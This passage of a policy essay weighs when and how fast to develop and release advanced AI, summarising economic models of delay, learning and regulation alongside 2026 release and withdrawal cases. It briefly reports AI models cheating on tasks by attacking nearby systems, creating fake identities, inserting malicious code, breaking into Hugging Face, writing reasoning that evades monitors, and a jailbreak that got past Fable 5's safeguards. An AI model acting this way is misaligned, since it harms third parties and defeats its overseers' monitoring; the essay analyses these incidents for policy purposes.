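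Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one. Computing power and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a more dangerous leap when it ended. A government might exempt its military, or a temporary pause might become permanent. A permanent pause is the most serious of these possibilities for people who think delay does the irreversible harm, because it would deprive every future generation of AI's benefits. That risk is a stronger objection to a treaty with no end date than to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

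### Whose lives and wishes count

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive today. Critics think this choice decides the result. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's whole future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom had already told another critic that he wouldn't endorse this moral view on its own, but that it may deserve some weight alongside others. He replied to Habryka that governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

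Habryka is right about that difference, and the last row of the table shows how much it matters. If only humanity's survival counts, the harm in waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the best wait starting from a 50% risk grows from seven years to 19. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. Anyone who gives future people even modest weight should want a longer wait than his new paper suggests.

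The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom's paper does consider relatives, but he thinks their effect roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their parents. This answers the concern about living relatives, but not the wish that humanity should go on. Bostrom agreed that this wish needed a separate analysis, which he has not written.

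In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to that order of work. He argues that a writer is responsible for what he publishes first, and that a policymaker could easily read Bostrom's calculation as advice. He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, a subject Bostrom leaves out. Existing polls suggest that most Americans would not consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

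Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that one can assess how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. His paper also shows that those interests conflict. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and healthy. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore usually bring the launch forward. Consent alone doesn't resolve this conflict, because a majority could vote against the people with the most urgent reasons to launch.

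### The 1,400 years and other medicine

The result of the first test depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average person's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 a conservative figure because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying a mind onto a computer. But that defence assumes that superintelligence can defeat ageing. Another commenter pointed out that the models allow for only two outcomes, long life or death. They omit a superintelligence that obeys a few powerful people, who might use it to subjugate everyone else.

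Critics also asked why the cures must come from superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of ageing-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for as long as 50 years. But he doubts that weaker AI will cut death rates quickly, because treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients.

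Those trials would also slow down the cures that a superintelligence discovered, so its launch would not end most deaths at once, contrary to the model's assumption. The harm from a delay also depends on what is delayed. Under Amodei's waiting period, medical researchers could keep using existing models. Someone who wants cures soon can support the waiting period if today's models, used well, are enough to find many of them.

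### What growth alone is worth

The economist Charles Jones modeled a related tradeoff between wealth and extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction, and society chooses how long to run it before stopping for good. Each additional year of AI makes people richer in every later year but adds a small chance of extinction.

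Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster, so that each extra 1% is worth half as much once income has doubled, society should stop after four and a half years, with an extinction risk of about 4%. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. Jones had earlier found that, for the same reason, a rich society might sensibly restrain its growth to protect lives.

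Bostrom, summarizing Jones's paper, notes that the tolerable risk of extinction rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. Society is then weighing lives against lives, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does. Higher incomes are therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk, and the case for accepting one rests mainly on longer lives.

### Losing the lead to a rival state

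Another argument against delay is rivalry between states, which applies even if superintelligence cures no one. A state that slows down while its rival continues may lose its lead, and if AI speeds up AI research, the new leader could keep pulling away. When the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence.

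This argument assumes that a lost lead is lost for good, which is uncertain. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. AI might be different if it could improve itself quickly, but then the danger of losing control of it would also be greater.

The AI Futures Project estimates that America currently leads China by only four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, treats that year as time a government could spend on safety in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models a regulator that wants to keep the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month without any milestone arriving more than 12 months late.

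In this model, the company puts all of its computing power into safety research before it resumes development. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's delay it can match its original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario this reduces the chance of catastrophe during the period from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

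The 75% and the effectiveness of safety research are both the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured either. The plan works only if that research is at least roughly 70% as productive as Gan assumes. He also assumes the rival's timeline is fixed, although a real rival might speed up if it saw the leader pause. Still, in his model, a lead of several months is a reason to limit a slowdown, not necessarily to avoid one. Export controls on chips might lengthen the lead, though they take effect late.

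### When rivalry supports an agreement

If superintelligence escaped human control, it would endanger the country that built it as much as that country's rivals. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, use game theory to ask when this shared danger would lead two self-interested states to pause rather than race. They assume that pausing is safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

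A simplified version of their game shows why the answer varies. Suppose the two states are equally advanced, and each values winning the race safely at 1 and losing it safely at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning eventually, which is worth 0.5. If one state races alone, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is C times as bad as winning is good, and otherwise it wins. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3.

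Most people who took the 15% risk seriously would surely put C higher than that, since the catastrophe might be human extinction. But a mutual pause is fragile. If the other state races anyway and the overall risk stays at 15%, pausing gives up the chance of winning without making anyone safer. Both states pausing and both states racing are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

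If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, racing is the only stable outcome when C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, is below 2.3. A government that puts the risk at 1% would race unless it thought C was at least 49. If the risk is 15% but the loser of the race still receives 30% of the winner's benefit, a mutual pause is stable once C is above about 1.3. Rivalry is therefore a reason for speed when leaders think that the risk is tiny and that the loser will be at the winner's mercy, but a reason for an agreement when they fear a shared disaster more than second place and can check what the other side is doing.

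A larger gap between the states can produce a third result. The leader may be confident enough in its lead and worried enough about the danger to pause, while the other state races because it sees its only chance to overtake. An American pause announced without a Chinese commitment could lead to this, even if both governments understood the danger.

The US and China held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the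 leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

This weakens the claim that China will not discuss the subject at all, and an incident channel could help each side learn whether the other faces the same problems. But none of this limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other. American policy has not turned towards slowing down either, as David Sacks showed when he dismissed Amodei's plan soon after the Shenzhen meeting.

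Bostrom thinks a short, limited agreement might avoid some of the dangers of a permanent ban. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, neither could safely pause alone. The two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. They would have to work out these inspections well in advance, so even a government that expects to race until the last moment has a reason to start negotiating now.

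## Do we learn about the dangers by waiting or by using the systems?

In the earlier release example, the company was right to hold its model back for a year because it was certain to learn during that year whether the model was harmful. If it could have learned this only by releasing the model, waiting would have been a mistake. How fast to deploy AI therefore depends partly on how people discover its problems.

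Learning by waiting means finding out about a technology's dangers simply as time passes, for example while researchers study it in a laboratory, and learning by use means finding out by deploying it. Since 2023, economists have built models on each assumption and drawn sharply different advice from them.

### If time reveals the dangers

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that we learn about the dangers by waiting. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology has very harmful uses. If it does, there is a chance of about λ each year that they emerge, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and has a probability η of being unable to switch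 back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

Each year without bad news makes people more confident, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch to the new technology when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their yearly growth rates. ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and δ is the damage in that sector as a multiple of what the new technology produces there. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly chance that the harm emerges and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on.

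In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the chance of serious harm starts at 20%. That is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser harms. Any harm takes 20 years on average to emerge. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times what the technology produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best pace of adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8%, the best pace takes almost 60.

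Adoption of the faster-growing technology should take longer for two reasons. A mistake does more damage when the technology is better. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. By the paper's formula, however, the safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18. The sectors with the most to lose should wait about 16 years longer.

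Those decades are a poor basis for planning, because they follow from the assumption that the harm takes 20 years to emerge. If it took two years on average, the same formula would give about 12 years for the slower technology and 13 for the faster one. The result also reverses in sectors where a disaster would cost less than AI produces, so faster progress there is a reason to adopt AI sooner. The model only works if growth stays below the discount rate, here 4%, so it can't represent the 10% annual growth in Jones's example.

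Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it were disastrous for a democracy. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and letting firms in the other sectors decide for themselves when to adopt it.

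### If only use reveals them

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and gets very different results. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a model with two periods. If a share x of society adopts AI in the first period and AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices before the second is also x. If nobody adopts it, nobody learns anything. When no harm has appeared, the estimated chance of harm falls from μ to

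μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If half of society adopts AI and nothing goes wrong, for example, an estimate of 20% falls to 11%.

Let b be the benefit of AI in each of two periods, μ the chance that it is harmful, and d the damage if it is, with d larger than b. Let β be the weight that society gives to the second period. If society can stop using AI later, adopting it everywhere at once is worth b − μd + β(1 − μ)b. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (Gans's 2024 draft mistakenly has a minus sign in the denominator.) With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, society should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 39%. If it could learn nothing, the limit would be 25%. Between these limits, it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn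 whether AI is harmful.

If society can't stop using AI later, the case for caution returns. The table shows how much of society should adopt AI in the first period, calculated with the same numbers. In the last two rows, there is a one-half chance that time alone reveals a harm.

| How people learn of a harm | Can society stop later? | Adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | Adoption if the chance of harm is 27% |
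|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | Everyone | Nobody |
| Only through use | Yes | Everyone | Everyone |
| Only through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| Through time alone | Yes | Everyone | Nobody |
| Through time alone | No | Nobody | Nobody |

Two governments that both put the chance of harm at 27% could therefore reasonably choose opposite policies if they disagree about how the harm would come to light. Whether society can stop using the systems matters about as much. If people learn through use, being able to stop raises the best level of adoption from 45% to 100%.

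However, the model makes learning by use look unusually good because it assumes that full adoption is certain to reveal any harm within one period. Few people would expect that of a danger that takes years to build up or depends on one determined criminal misusing the system. Gans's own advice is more cautious than the results in the table. In his June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

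Better defences weaken this case for speed because they reduce the damage d. Society then gains less from discovering a harm early, although adoption also becomes less dangerous. Supporters of resilience who want fast deployment therefore have to rely more on AI's direct benefits and less on what people would learn by using it.

### How large a trial should be

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such an experiment. A developer can release a system to n users out of a population of N. The chance of learning something useful is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which learning is certain and α is a number below 1. When a full release looks too risky, the best trial has

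n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. The ratio Λ compares the expected future gain from knowing more with the cost of exposing one more person now. If α is one half, halving Λ cuts the best trial to a quarter of its size.

Unregulated developers run larger trials than is best for society, because they bear little of the harm and tend to be optimistic about it. Taxing the damage doesn't fully correct this, since an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. A regulator who knew exactly how optimistic each developer was could adjust the tax, but developers would have reason to misreport their beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to decide whether a system needs a limited trial, and then approve or withdraw it based on the results, though their model assumes that withdrawal works.

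When the paper was first presented, many people found it implausible that a company would deliberately restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos, under the name Project Glasswing. The paper quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who accepts that the risks are real and thinks the only appropriate way to address them "is to ship product and learn". Both companies can claim to be learning from use, but a trial with selected partners puts far fewer people at risk than a general release.

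### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People probably learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. A firm decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can never go back to a lower level. Higher levels reveal more about the dangers, and so does time spent at the same level. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any sequence of levels, but doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

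Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst case, meaning the best guaranteed result whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk. An adaptive speed limit achieves this. At each date t, the regulator works out the level Lₜ that it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. The rule for the firm's own level, lₜ, is then

charge at date t = 0 if lₜ ≤ Lₜ, and infinite if lₜ > Lₜ

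The firm can therefore expand freely up to Lₜ but no further. The regulator sets each new limit based on the latest evidence, so permitted growth can speed up, slow down or stop.

The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can't do better than to control the technology directly. No policy can therefore guarantee a better outcome than direct control. Under the speed limit, a firm that knows more can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. Since it likes risk more than society does, it will slow down only when it has learned something discouraging, which is when society would want it to slow down too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the guaranteed outcome.

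Other policies can offer the same guarantee, but the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. Any policy with this guarantee must set the same limit and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. It could still add payments below the limit, such as a fee that the firm gets back as it approaches the limit. But once the firm had paid, the regulator would want to cancel the refund, because the refund would reward the firm for continuing after discouraging news. Without the refund, a worried firm would stop early, which is better for society. A firm that expected the regulator to change its mind could also act now to influence the later rules. A speed limit alone includes no such promise, so the regulator has no reason to break it.

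Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer, as in Bostrom's timing model. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy when their model includes this effect. Among current proposals, the agency-set capability thresholds in Amodei's November outline are closer to such a limit than a fixed 60-day wait is. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how low the limit should be, and they think society may still be some distance from needing one.

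The guarantee also covers only the worst case. A regulator that knew how a firm learned could do better with a policy designed for that firm. The limit is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, which supports Winter and Bullock's case for hiring experts early.

A hard limit is particularly useful against rare, extreme harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe "weak optimism", in which each step without a disaster makes a firm just confident enough to continue, although society would stop if it held the same belief. Under a tax without a hard limit, society's possible loss has no upper bound.

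A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that a rare danger doesn't exist. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hidden danger exists, and that if it does, it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year. Three years without a disaster would lower the 20% estimate only to about 18%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm since. That reason is weak for rare dangers, but their other reason, that building larger models has taught people a great deal, is better.

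### Deploy, try or wait

A bank or hospital that buys AI has a smaller version of the same problem. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares three choices for such a firm: full deployment now, a small trial now, or waiting until the next generation of AI arrives. Suppose AI has quality m today and an uncertain quality M in the next period, with average M̄. The firm's skill at using it is k, and one period's profit before costs is skill times quality. Deployment costs I, which the firm can't recover, and a trial costs p. Skill rises to k₁ after a deployment and to k₂ after a trial. A deployed system captures only a share s of later improvements, because the firm has built its work around today's model. The values are

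- deploy: km − I + βk₁[m + s(M̄ − m)]
- wait: β × the average of (kM − I), counting losses as zero
- trial: −p + β × the average of (k₂M − I), counting losses as zero

Losses count as zero in the last two because the firm can decide not to deploy. A trial beats both alternatives exactly when its cost p is less than the value of that later decision minus the larger of the other two values. The table shows Tewari's example, with m = 1, k = 0.8, k₁ = 1, k₂ = 1.2, I = 2, p = 0.12 and β = 0.95.

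| Average quality of the next AI | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Trial | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can make it sensible to commit later. When the expected quality is 1.8, the firm should deploy now if its system would capture at least 48% of the improvement. When the expected quality is 2.4, that threshold rises to 73%. Greater uncertainty about future AI also favours trials and waiting, since the firm can ignore a disappointing model and adopt a good one.

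A trial is worthwhile only if the firm learns something that will still be useful with the next model, such as how to measure errors or which cases need a person's judgement. The firm learns little from a polished demonstration that staff would have to rebuild for each new model. The numbers are illustrative. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, though advice to delay full deployment would hardly help a company sell AI.

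The firm in Tewari's paper learns how to profit from AI, whereas society in Gans's paper learns whether AI is harmful. A bank can run an excellent trial of an AI model without learning whether the same model helps criminals. A government therefore can't assume that thousands of company trials will amount to a safety test.

### Where dangers have come to light

Some faults appear only in use because they depend on the setting, as with Epic's sepsis tool. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Gans's assumptions fit faults like these well, since use revealed them and the owner could remove the product.

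Gans argues that tests before release work best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world, as building materials do, and work badly when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI might demotivate pupils at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them better personal teaching. Laboratory tests would detect only the first effect, which could lead to a useful product being blocked. They could also lead to the approval of a social media algorithm whose harm takes longer to appear.

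A small trial may not help with these social effects either, because a thousand users can't show what happens to elections or the job market when everyone uses a system. For such effects, κ in the formula of Guerreiro and colleagues is close to the whole population, so a small trial would have little chance of revealing them. If society also can't go back, the most useful evidence will probably come from places or sectors that adopt AI earlier than others. Acemoglu and Lensman leave experiments of this kind for future research.

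Dangerous capabilities are different, because testers can look for many of them before a model's public release. Anthropic knew before any general release that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws. If Anthropic had relied on general use to reveal this, it might have learned of it from successful attacks. Waiting makes sense for this kind of danger, as long as people use the time for tests and repairs. Tests still have limits. For example, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for AI research.

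Loss of control of an AI system fits neither the simple assumption that we learn by waiting nor the one that we learn by using the systems. Studying weak models for longer may teach us little about strong ones, and using a strong one means running the risk. Even a test can do harm, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach of moving up a little, looking for trouble and then deciding again suits this danger best. It would help much less if no minor incidents came before a major one, because the regulator would have nothing to learn from at the lower levels.

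These cases are too few to show how often each method works, and they are a biased sample. Faults that customers find make the news more often than faults that a company finds and fixes before release, so published cases probably understate how much testing catches.

### Rivals and use inside the company

None of these models includes much competition between developers. Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo model one firm. Tewari mentions rivals only as a loss to subtract from the value of trials and waiting. In the second row of Tewari's table, immediate deployment is better than a trial only if being late would lose the firm more than 0.215, almost twice what the trial is worth. A developer racing to build the next frontier model might well lose that much, but an ordinary bank probably wouldn't.

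Competition also changes what a speed limit can achieve. If the limit covers one developer and others continue, the technology advances anyway. If it covers all of them, the guarantee holds, but society may lose the benefit of what the firms know, because a developer that finds a worrying fault might slow down if it had no rivals, but go as fast as the limit allows if it does.

A larger gap is that the models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues leave out use inside the company. They assume that a system without outside users does no harm and that nobody learns from it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents contradicts both assumptions. Developers can learn a great deal from internal use, while outsiders bear some of the risk and learn only what the company tells them.

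Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit could cover internal use, because they count development as well as deployment. But the regulator would have to know how capable a company's unreleased models were. If it saw only released products, it would set the limit using old information, which would be most out of date when AI was speeding up AI research. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the regulator how capable the unreleased models were.

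## Can a release be taken back?

Information gained after a model's release helps a developer only if the developer can still act on it, most directly by withdrawing the model. In the earlier release example, releasing immediately was as good as waiting a year only if withdrawal could prevent about 88% of the damage. Whether a real withdrawal could prevent that much depends on how the developer released the model.

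### Four ways to release a model

| Way of releasing | What the developer can still do | What remains after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Stop the model at once | Code it wrote, newer models it helped to train, and any damage it did outside the company |
| Access for selected organisations | Cut off each organisation | Software flaws they found and whatever else they learned |
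| General access through the developer's own servers | Block some requests, ban some users or cut off everyone | Copied answers, attacks that users have already prepared, and customers who depend on the model |
| Published weights | Publish a better model | The model itself, in every copy that anyone downloaded |

Even tests before a release can have lasting effects. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Among other things, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. If that code had gone in, ending the test would not have removed it. A thief could also copy a private model's weights and publish them.

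When a developer releases a model only to selected organisations, the main thing it cannot take back is what they learn from it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders in April 2026, and in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws. Anthropic could end the defenders' access, but they would still know about any flaws they had found. That is good if the software's makers fix the flaws before attackers learn of them.

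Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, and attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A restricted model used to find flaws can therefore help attackers who never use it, unless software makers deliver updates faster.

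### Safeguards before proof

Developers can also release a model with safeguards that they may later relax. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against misuse and theft, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required these protections unless the company could show that the model was far enough below a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections before any of its models needed them, because it expected later models to carry more risk.

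The company has reason to add safeguards before there is proof that they are needed. It can loosen them later if they turn out to be unnecessary, but it can't take back an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra, its next major model. In its 7 August statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Had it waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days developing a critical model under weaker rules.

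### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had used. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor what people ask Fable 5 to do. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them usually still gets nothing dangerous.

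Before the release, people looking for ways past the model's safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such techniques, so it relies partly on detecting attacks and responding to them. It keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to help trace attacks. When it learns of a new technique, it can retrain the classifiers, because its customers never hold the weights.

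### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

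The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If these tests were fair, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers, who could have used another model.

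Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic partly blames the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four measures: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would give officials a reason to respond to minor jailbreaks with repairs and reserve withdrawal for serious ones.

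The order was also crude because it depended on users' nationality, which the company could not check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based access controls. These would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but it would have to collect more personal information.

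Officials acted earlier with OpenAI's next model. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said it was acting at the government's request and expected a general release within weeks.

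Starting with a limited release is easier on customers than a withdrawal, because nobody loses a model they already use. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, and the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was also days old. Neither case shows what would happen if a developer had to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had built their work around for a year. Withdrawal would be just as easy technically, but the developer and the government would face much more pressure to leave the model running.

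### The pause on Astra

OpenAI's August pause was narrower than many headlines implied. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

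OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models, which investigate and alert staff if they find a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August.

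OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, tried to cheat this way 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment research for Astra's better behaviour, so the pause alone can't explain the result. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked it to evade monitoring, and some of the new safeguards depend on reading that reasoning.

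On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations, and it planned to give all paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. The restriction on what the model would do lasted longer. For ordinary users, Astra reviewed code and repaired flaws but refused to write working attacks. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities first.

OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra may be the first time a frontier company has promised to slow one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days before OpenAI described the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI paused without waiting for its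 main rival, which shows that a company can pause alone for a few weeks.

### What open weights leave of a restricted release

All of these restrictions assume the developer keeps control of the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

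A restricted release therefore protects people only until someone publishes an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on what one measures.

| Measurement | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points on its index |
| AISI, cyber capability, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
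| AISI, cyber capability, models released in spring and early summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

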